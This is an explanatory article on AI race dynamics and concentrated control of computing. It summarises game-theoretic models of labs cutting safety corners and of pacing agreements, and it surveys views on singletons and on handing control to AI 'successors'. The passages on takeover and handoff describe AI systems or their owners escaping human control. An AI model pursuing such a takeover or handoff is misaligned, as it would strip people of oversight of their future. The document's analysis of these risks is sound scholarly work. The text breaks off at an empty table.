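# Arms races and monopoly over computing as risks of a transition to machine intelligence

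## What are the two risks, and where do the terms come from?

In a transition to machine intelligence, machines would take over most of the world's important thinking and decision-making from people. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems would carry out research, plan investments, and advise or replace the people who now command armies and run ministries. Nobody knows when this will happen, or whether it will. Much of the writing about its dangers concerns how the machines would behave, especially alignment, the problem of building AI that pursues the goals its makers intend. Two other dangers come from the builders and owners of AI, and could arise even if the machines had no flaws. Rival companies or states could rush and accept risks that none of them wants, or a single owner could gain control of the computers on which AI runs, and with it power over everyone who relies on AI.

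The case for expecting a fast transition depends on growth rates. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the work each unit of it can do at the same level of ability grows about tenfold a year. Together, these rates imply that what they call the AI population grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. At these rates, machine research effort would be 25 times as large a year after it matched human effort, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress to follow in less than ten years. This conclusion holds only if the trends last until machine effort matches human effort, which is the assumption most open to dispute. They also acknowledge that fields that depend on slow or expensive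 experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

If engineers solve the alignment problem completely, the machines will do what their owners want, so it matters a great deal who the owners are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. MacAskill and his co-author want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply spread across democratic countries, and they think agreements to share power are feasible only if work on them starts before the acceleration does.

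People might also give up control on purpose. According to an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that published the paper, the main argument for such a handoff is that AIs should come to make much better decisions than people on a range of consequential subjects. The essay also discusses the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise people or gradually take away their power.

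### The race, the monopoly and the supply chain

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains by reaching a capability before its rivals. The growth figures above suggest why being first could matter so much. If one developer's AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, a rival six months behind on the same path would command only a fifth as much. In most industries a six-month lead is a modest comfort. Here it might look worth a good deal of danger. (The sum leaves out copying, which lets a rival catch up without repeating the leader's work.)

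"Arms race" refers more narrowly to competition between states for military or strategic power. Critics accuse the industry of conflating the two. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, describes an "arms-race logic" in which the companies must reach artificial general intelligence before China does, so any restraint on them looks unpatriotic. The institute responds that promoting national monopolies has not necessarily made nations more competitive. If the critics are right about the rhetoric, fear of a race can help create a monopoly.

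The computing substrate consists of the physical machines on which AI systems and people's digital lives run. A substrate monopoly is control of those machines by one company, state or alliance.

Getting such control would mean controlling at least one link in a long supply chain. The chain starts with the special minerals, metals and energy that all computing draws on, which the theorist Bratton calls the Earth layer in *Benjamin Bratton on Planetary Computation’s Next Phase*. Toolmakers sell the machines that make chips. Foundries use them to manufacture processors to other firms' designs, and memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory that feeds the processors data. Networking firms tie thousands of chips into one system. Cloud companies put the systems in data centres and rent them out; the few with the largest fleets, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, are called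 hyperscalers. Next come frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models of their time, and last come the makers of everyday products. The Business Engineer, a business newsletter, counts nine layers and judges that the leading foundry and the few makers of high-bandwidth memory now matter more than the chip designers, because they decide whose orders to fill. That is a commentator's opinion, but it illustrates well what a chokepoint is, namely a step with so few suppliers that one of them can cut off everyone who depends on it. A would-be monopolist could control one chokepoint without controlling most of the chain.

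### Faggella's essay

The phrase "substrate monopoly" seems to come from Daniel Faggella's Emerj essay *Substrate Monopoly*. The podcast London Futurists introduced him as the founder and head of research of Emerj, an AI research company. The essay refers to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 "in March" and to a mid-June speech on AI risk by the UN Secretary-General, which places it in the second half of 2023.

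Faggella writes that for the rest of this century, all economic, political and military competition between the most powerful nations or organisations will be about control of the "computational substrate" that houses human experience and AI. He means the computers that store and process AI's algorithms and data, and the servers that host people's work, messages, records and relationships, which he expects to become the whole of their lives. He says that whoever controls the substrate "effectively controls human destiny".

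He leads up to this with a short history of power. Mass extinctions emptied niches that surviving lineages then filled, as mammals did after the dinosaurs. Steam engines freed industry from its dependence on rivers, and on his account they did more to end the divine right of kings than the American founders or the French revolutionaries. These analogies support the modest point that a new technology can shift power to different people, but they give no particular reason to think that power will shift to data centres.

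Most of the Emerj essay surveys five kinds of player. The first is AI infrastructure developers, who supply the hardware. Faggella compares them to the people who sold shovels in the California gold rush, because everybody needs them and they run less risk. But they miss the biggest prize, since about all they can do with their position is threaten to withhold the hardware. The second is developers of core AGI models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, but Faggella means something well beyond that. These developers have talent, money and, for the moment, the best models. However, users reach those models through somebody else's browser, and open-source rivals were catching up. For the second point, he relies on a leaked memo in which a Google researcher wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters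 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

End-user companies, such as Apple, Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok, control the relationship with users, and Faggella thinks this makes them especially well placed. He gives the example of Apple, which used privacy settings against Meta's advertising business and fended off a lawsuit over its App Store from the games company Epic. Governments have legal power, weapons and surveillance, but lack people who understand AI. He can imagine a defence agency taking over a leading model through a contract that its developer "could not refuse", and he treats the United States and China as the only governments with much influence. He also lists intergovernmental organisations, but writes that nobody imagines they will win.

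Faggella argues that the user relationship will decide the matter because people will go to whichever system best satisfies their wants, whether for pleasure, power, entertainment or work, whatever hardware it runs on. The company that personalises fastest will probably build that system.

This fits badly with Faggella's own thesis. If control of the servers is control of human destiny, the owners of the servers ought to be the favourites, yet he finds it hard to imagine the infrastructure developers getting any further than they have. The two claims are consistent only for a company that has both the users and the data centres. Faggella partly recognises this when he remarks that, for now, only the end-user giants can afford the computing that the most powerful models need. But if a company with a billion users rents its servers, their owner can still cut it off.

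Some of the essay's arguments don't depend on a forecast. Software cannot run without hardware, so whoever owns the hardware can refuse service. A company that stands between a product and its users can dictate terms, as Apple did. The claim that human life will move into virtual worlds is conjecture. Faggella predicts that people will come to prefer digital reality, that a large share of people in rich countries will spend most of their time "plugged in" through brain-computer interfaces, and that AGI will arrive as virtual reality becomes ubiquitous. His evidence is mostly from Japan: falling birth rates, a high suicide rate, reportedly more than a million shut-ins, and a survey in which 30% of 2,706 men and 26% of 2,570 women were not looking for a relationship. None of this measures a preference for virtual life, and all of it could have other causes. In a podcast that TechTarget's *A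 vision of an AI future that might not include humans* covers, he made a more modest prediction, that most people will have some kind of AI agent to interact with all the time.

The word "all" in his central claim is conjecture too, since states also compete over land, energy and trade routes. Without that word or the virtual worlds, his thesis still holds in a narrower form: if AI does most of the important thinking, the computers that run it become worth fighting over.

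Faggella argues that AGI policy must be global and must guard against "true monopoly", with intergovernmental bodies as the arbiter that distributes the power of AGI systems. He cites as a precedent the global minimum tax on companies, which the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, organised and 138 countries endorsed, although he concedes that the tax was not yet a reality. The tax is a fair precedent for governments acting together against companies they all find too strong, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the United States and China would give up an advantage that each hopes to deny the other. Faggella also suggests a worldwide vote, held in virtual reality, with a veto over bodies such as the UN, and he admits that the idea is utopian.

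Researchers rarely use his phrase. They write of compute concentration, where "compute" covers the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI, or more broadly of power concentration. In the law-review article *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen (2025) warns that generative AI needs "large concentrations of compute" and so is likely to reinforce the advantages of the most dominant states and platform companies. "Concentration" is the more practical term because it comes in degrees, which market shares can measure, while a full monopoly may never happen.

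### One decision-maker at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in remarks in 2002, before the AI boom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code so widespread and well enforced that following it is in everyone's interest.

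Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad. It could solve coordination problems that may defeat a world of many independent powers. The first he lists is dangerous arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. The risk is that everyone would depend on a single power, which might turn out to be a bad one. When a state ruins itself today, rivals overtake it or intervene, some of its people leave, technology seeps in from abroad, and reformers can point to happier neighbours. None of these correctives would operate under a bad singleton, and Bostrom allows that it might last for ever. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. He offered this as an opinion, and the past trend is weak evidence that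 societies will go on to form a singleton.

A race is one way a singleton could arise. In the 2005 note, Bostrom describes an agency that gains a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses it to stop others from catching up. Such a lead is now usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the EA Forum entry on singletons also cites, popularized the phrase.

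These ideas are distinct. A substrate monopoly might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but a company that owned every data centre in a country would still face that country's police and army. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it, and then no singleton would result. States could also create a singleton by treaty while computing stayed spread among them.

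### Friends and opponents of machine successors

In the Emerj essay, Faggella writes that AI should serve humans until they are ready to "hand over the baton". He has since built a podcast and a series of events around the AI that would take over, which he calls a worthy successor. A news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces describes it as an intelligence so powerful and wise that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. One guest on the podcast, the cosmologist Martin Rees, regards humanity as a stepping stone to artificial minds that design their own successors, according to the notes to The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*.

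Someone with this hope has his own reason to dislike a race. Faggella wants a successor that is conscious and capable of "autopoiesis", or self-generation, but the first AGI might have neither quality. In his closing talk at one of the events, as summarised in Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future*, he warned that the race to AGI is going ahead recklessly and without enough moral reflection. A monopolist, meanwhile, might never hand over control to a successor. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo treat human rivalry as a reason for succession. They propose passing technological governance to a society of AI agents because people may use weapons of mass destruction.

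Opponents of replacing humanity with AI appeal to human flourishing and dignity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts that the former congressman Brad Carson protested at one of Faggella's symposiums that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical condemned a culture of power that the AI race drives, especially in remote warfare, and also addressed corporate power, according to RTVI's *«ИИ не познал любовь»*, a Russian news report. Persuasion's *What the Pope Is Telling Us* interprets his position as resting on the belief that human dignity does not depend on intelligence, so a machine's greater intelligence gives it no claim to humanity's place.

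These labels don't cover everyone's views. Vox calls people who welcome machine heirs "AI successionists", but Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term hides a larger group who reject machine heirs and want transformed versions of themselves to replace the human species. Other people expect to lose control but don't welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who considers permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI better than everybody dying, though not the preferred outcome. Teslo objects that such futures leave little room for people to determine their own lives. The technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, would rather see billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two running everything.

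## Why might developers who all fear a disaster still race?

Hardly anyone, even among people who welcome machine successors, wants developers to build them carelessly. Developers may do so anyway, even if they sincerely fear the result. The usual explanation is that safety tests take time and computing that a team could otherwise use to get ahead. If the first team to finish takes most of the reward, a careful team may end up with very little. A disaster would also harm everybody, so a team that gave up the prize to be cautious could still suffer from a rival's mistake.

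In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two forces that push labs to race. The first is the contest for the prize. The second is a "hazard externality", meaning a cost that a lab imposes on others. A lab keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Labs would neglect some of this harm even without a prize to fight over, and they would still want to win even if they bore all of it.

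### The leader and the runner-up

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and several later models extend it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise works as intended.

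A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second could have a high e without hating its rivals.

The authors look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team leads the second by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only with a safety below s − D, because it has to make up the whole gap by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth just under s − D to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, which is the value it places on the leader's success multiplied by the chance of that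 success. It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, or, rearranged, s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

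The leader can't take more care than this without losing to the runner-up. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) calculate the runner-up's level of care as (1 − e)D/e, where e is enmity and D is the leader's initial lead. In the example with enmity of 0.5, this is 0.2. The runner-up starts 0.2 behind but takes 0.2 less care than the leader, so their scores are level.

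Both teams would be better off if both chose full safety. The leader would still win, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.4, and the runner-up would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the runner-up could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and collect nearly 0.8. The leader could respond with a small cut of its own, the runner-up with another, and so on down to 0.4 and 0.2. Both teams understand the danger, but each cut is a sensible response to the one before it.

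### Rivals, enmity and knowledge

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that ability matters a lot compared with the speed a team can gain by skipping precautions. They solve the model for three states of knowledge. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
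|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. The authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Hostility plays a similar role in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states. If the rivals are only moderately adversarial, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

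Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take big risks here, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. This gives little support for splitting up AI companies, because it applies only when the danger is already small.

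Knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows a rival is just behind can tell exactly whether a small cut in safety would change the result, while a team with no information can't. The paper calls this an information hazard, although the table shows that full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower.

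This result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In a version by Emery-Xu and colleagues that adds luck, a better score only improves a team's odds, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. The danger generally grows with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more tempting when a small lead is likely to settle the race. Full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, it becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 in score makes a team about 1.8 times as likely to win as its rival. Below that, full knowledge reduces the danger on balance, because teams that learn they are far apart cut fewer corners, and this outweighs the extra corners cut by close rivals.

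They find both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race, but in the satellite race information sped things up. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind in a contest they had not hurried to win, and they launched their own satellite four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't count as tests of it.

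In another change to the model, the loser also runs dangerous trials. Each team then takes less care, because its caution provides only part of the total safety. When neither team knows its capability, enmity is 1, and both teams' precautions count equally, each takes half as much care as it would if only the winner's precautions counted.

### When carelessness spreads

Whereas these teams calculate, *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models teams that tend to copy whoever is earning more. It uses evolutionary game theory, which follows how such copying spreads strategies through a population.

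Pairs of virtual teams, drawn from a population of 100, race through W rounds of development. In each round they split an income b from their existing products in proportion to their speeds, and the first to complete all the rounds wins a much larger prize B. A careful team pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. A careless team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed v, so it finishes in W/v rounds. But in any round it may get caught and earn nothing from that round, and with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

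In the paper's model, some teams are always careful, some are always careless, and some start carefully and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. The paper calculates how much of the time each strategy dominates in the long run.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If both teams are careful, they finish together and take half the prize each. If both are careless, they still take half each but finish v times as fast, so each earns v times as much per round unless disaster strikes. Both teams therefore do better when both are careful if 1 > v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/v, where p is the probability of disaster when both are careless.

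That would suit the teams as a group, but carelessness can still spread among them because a careless team takes the whole prize from a careful one. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival. A careless team can expect the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, while a careful team can expect half and nothing. Carelessness therefore earns three times as much on average, before allowing for speed (v) and the chance of disaster (p). With those included, careful play wins out only when 1 > 3v(1 − p), so p must exceed 1 − 1/(3v).

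If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are a 33% and a 78% chance of disaster. Above 78%, teams learn to be careful without any rules. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though every team would do better if all were careful, so regulation would help. Below 33%, carelessness also spreads, but it raises the teams' average earnings, so Han and colleagues conclude that rules against it would do harm. With five teams in each race, the lower threshold stays at 33% but the upper one rises to 94%, because a single careless team can take the prize from all the others.

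Copying a rival's last move supports cooperation in repeated games but achieves nothing in a short race. By the time a team retaliates against a careless rival, the rival is ahead and goes on to win.

In a long race the prize is so remote that teams' choices depend on the income they earn along the way, and teams have time to retaliate against careless rivals. The authors' standard figures are an income of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1. Two careful teams then earn 1 each per round and two careless teams earn 2 each, if nobody is checking and no disaster occurs. Carelessness pays better for the pair as long as the chance of disaster is below 50%, but teams that copy their rivals can keep carelessness in check once that chance passes 25%. Between 25% and 50%, teams may be more careful than their own earnings justify, and the authors would have regulators encourage risk in that range. If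 a careless team has an even chance of being discovered in each round, the 50% and 25% thresholds fall to 33% and 17%.

These conclusions about regulation need care, because "welfare" in the model means the average earnings of the racing teams and leaves out bystanders. The model also counts speed as a benefit, since it averages the prize over the rounds it takes to win. If earnings were instead totalled over a whole short race, two careful teams would share the same prize as two careless ones and run no risk, so carelessness would never be better for both. The case for leaving low-risk races alone therefore rests on getting the results sooner. That may be persuasive for a medical tool whose failure would ruin only its maker, but it is much less so for a system that could kill people who had no part in the race.

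The population in this model is also unusually even, because any team may meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the teams in networks instead. A grid in which every team has four neighbours changes almost nothing. In networks where a few teams have very many rivals and most have few, careless play becomes rarer under nearly all conditions, and regulators might achieve a lot by influencing the few best-connected teams. This finding may apply to the wide market for AI products, but the handful of frontier developers all compete with one another and so look more like the even population, where the need for rules was greater.

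### How much rests on the assumptions

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, and in Han's, most teams never change their behaviour. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Racing to Ruin* (both 2026) let rivals respond over time, and restraint can then hold under some conditions. It is also unclear whether real people would act as the equations require, which is a question for work such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

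Both models assume that safety work only slows a developer down. Some of it surely does, but an AI system that reliably does what its users ask is both safer and easier to sell, so work on that kind of safety would not slow a developer down in the same way. If all safety work were like this, the race to cut corners would disappear. Making safety research more productive reduces risk less when developers respond by moving faster. Gan follows three labs through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs start with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge each month, that chance would fall to 63% if the labs kept to the same speed, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up.

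The single prize matters more. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. Making the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 29 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, the chance would be 12%. These figures show the direction of the effect but little about its real size. The starting values come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race as fast as that scenario assumed. Even within the model, the contest accounts for 91% of the extra danger from racing if it is removed before the hazard externality, but 39% if it is removed afterwards.

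The racers' own choices partly determine how much a loser keeps. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a promise by every developer to give away a fixed share of any enormous profits. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it works like lower enmity in Armstrong's formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, a promise to give away half would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4 if developers valued the donations as much as their own profits. If they valued the donations only 60% as much, safety would rise to 0.32. Bova, Müller and Harack acknowledge that a winner might also become too powerful for anyone to enforce its promise. For states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the winner's advantage vary from nothing to winner-takes-all, since a friendly winner might leave the loser well off and a hostile one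 might subjugate it.

In Han's main model, only the careless team suffers in a disaster, while in Armstrong's everyone does. In an extension, Han and colleagues make a careful team lose some or all of its gains when its careless rival has a disaster. This doesn't change the thresholds for a short race, because a careful team that has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose. In a long race, carelessness spreads further because a team's own caution no longer protects it.

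Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to launch an AI that might ruin both of them. Because the ruin would be the same for each player whoever launched, it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Making the catastrophe worse therefore has no effect on when they launch. It only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which players launch even though the expected result is a loss. He assumes that the winner takes everything and the loser's payoff is about zero, and he finds that sharing the prize or imposing heavy enough liability would eliminate the region. But nobody could collect damages after an extinction, a weakness Tan partly concedes, so liability would have to deter people beforehand.

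Disaster is just as widely shared in Armstrong's model, but the model leads to the opposite conclusion about fear. Enmity (e) measures how bad a rival's success is relative to a disaster, so a worse disaster means lower enmity. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a company and coming second is worth nothing. If the company would lose only the prize in a disaster, e is 1. If it would also lose a further 100, a rival's success lies halfway between victory and disaster, and e is 0.5. If the further loss is 900, e falls to 0.1, and a leader who is 0.2 ahead can choose complete safety.

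The two models differ over what a team achieves by holding back. In Armstrong's model, the runner-up can let a more careful leader go first, so the more it fears a disaster, the more reason it has to stay behind. In Tan's model, the race has already begun, each player expects the other to launch, and waiting does not reduce the danger. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first, but he objects that it describes players who have not yet started. A developer that is sure its rivals will launch regardless can therefore greatly fear a disaster and still see no point in slowing down.

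## When would rivals slow down together?

Developers are seldom that sure about one another. They watch their rivals for years and can change speed at any time, so if one slows down, the others may follow. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when profit-seeking firms would slow down together without a government making them. They wrote it soon after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

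### Two firms and a safety level

Each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). A firm's capability is its total past progress. A safety level rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below this level. Once that firm's capability exceeds it, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for ever. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens if it hasn't already, stays the same or rises as capability pulls further ahead of safety. If a firm pauses above the safety level, its AI remains dangerous until safety catches up.

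A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose that both firms stand exactly at the safety level. If both advance at speed g, they face no danger and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). For each unit of present profit, that future is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh convert the changing danger into a single "effective hazard", λ, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth the same. Racing is then worth

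1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to the speed of safety. Pacing is worthwhile if the danger costs more than this lost growth.

In the paper's numerical case, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9. The danger needs to be at least 0.5, so the condition holds easily. Pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345. (The unit of time has no calendar meaning, and these figures are not estimates for real firms.)

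### Why a better outcome may not happen

A firm can choose only its own speed. If both firms slow down, each loses some growth but suffers less from its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone loses the same growth, (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example, but suffers just as much from its rival's progress as before. The danger must therefore be greater to make slowing down alone worthwhile than to make slowing down together worthwhile.

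The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the effective hazard in the example is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing from the safety level is not, because either firm would do better by breaking away. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but universal racing is not, because the leading firm would gain by keeping to the safety level for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

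In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the leader is at the safety level and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader races at once, its future is worth 0.345. If it slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then slows down too, the leader's future is worth 0.370 by the paper's formula. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340 and would have done better to race from the start.

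A threat can also keep the firms pacing together: if either breaks away, both race forever. In the example, if the hazard rate never exceeds 1, the threat works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. It is credible because each firm would want to race once the other did.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. If the hazard is constant whenever capability exceeds the safety level, raising the rate of safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two thresholds in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard grows during a race, because the hazard is greatest late in the race. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety improves almost as fast as a racing firm's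 capability.

Whether rivals slow down together depends heavily on where they start. If capability is already far above the safety level, the leader races forever, even under the strategy that produces pacing from other starting points, because it would have to pause too long, still exposed to the danger, before safety caught up. In the model, everyone can see the safety level, whereas real developers can't and disagree about whether current systems have already passed it. The model's race also has no end point, so a firm that falls behind keeps earning something. Fudenberg and Koh note that assuming firms ignore any harm to the public works against pacing. Firms that cared about that harm would be more willing to slow down.

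### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring in profit and create danger.

A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and keeps that lead if the rival then races too. The longer the delay, the more a firm gains by cheating. If the effective hazard is below the lower threshold, pacing fails however short the delay, and if it is above the upper threshold, pacing can hold however long the delay. Between the thresholds, if the hazard rate also stays below the upper one, pacing holds only up to a certain delay. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values from the example, the paper's formula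 gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time, during which a cheating firm could get about 0.3 ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, follow their internal research.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing a rival's capability can make disaster more likely, because the two papers consider different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are, then choose once how much safety to adopt, and nobody can respond to that choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know from the start that they are level. They later learn whether the rival has kept to the pace, and they can act on it.

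A real monitoring scheme would probably reveal both kinds of information, and Tan expects the effect to change over time. Early on, proof that a rival is years from a launch would let a developer stop worrying about being beaten and concentrate on safety. Near the end, a lagging developer that sees a rival about to launch might rush to release an unsafe system first. Tan doesn't derive this from his equations, but it is a reason to agree on what happens at the end of the race before monitoring starts.

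### Three labs and a common rule

The labs in Gan's model have less freedom. Each chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps to it for the whole takeoff. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Every lab's compute doubles every six months. Safety knowledge accumulates, and a year's accumulation cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

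Racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, which produces the 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff. The rule cuts the share to 0.06%, lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6%.

A share of 0.06% is close to a ban, and the arithmetic of arrival dates explains why the rule has to go so low. Compute quadruples every year, and research capacity grows with its square root, so at a fixed share capacity doubles every year. The labs need the same total amount of research whatever their pace. If x is the research share in percent and T is the number of months the takeoff lasts, then

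2^(T/12) − 1 = √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

Halving a lab's research effort, from a 50% share to 25%, delays arrival by only about four months, because the slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips. In the formula, the square root is 1.41 and the last bracket is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 2.59. Then 2^(T/12) is 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. With x at 0.06, the same formula gives 69 months.

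Short delays therefore provide only limited safety. If the common rule may add no more than a year, the best result is a share of 7.7%, a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

To separate the forces behind the race, Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, where 1% is roughly one percentage point of risk when the risk is small. Under the common rule, the month must remove 0.25% to make up for receiving the rewards later. A lab acting alone removes only a third of the danger that three labs would remove by waiting together, but it bears the full loss from its own delay, so it would require three times as much, or 0.75%. The extra 0.5% is the hazard externality. Waiting also worsens the lab's odds of winning the prize, which adds 7.5%. In total, a racing lab requires about 8.3%,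 33 times what the common rule requires.

It is harder to say how much of the danger comes from the contest and how much from labs' neglect of harm to others, because the two multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the harm will take three times the risk for the same prize. Making labs count all the harm, with the contest still in place, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing only the contest lowers it to 12%. The contest accounts for 91% of the extra danger if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second, an average of 65%. When full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, and the neglected harm to others matters more.

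Adding labs makes the race worse:

| Labs | Hazard that a month's delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
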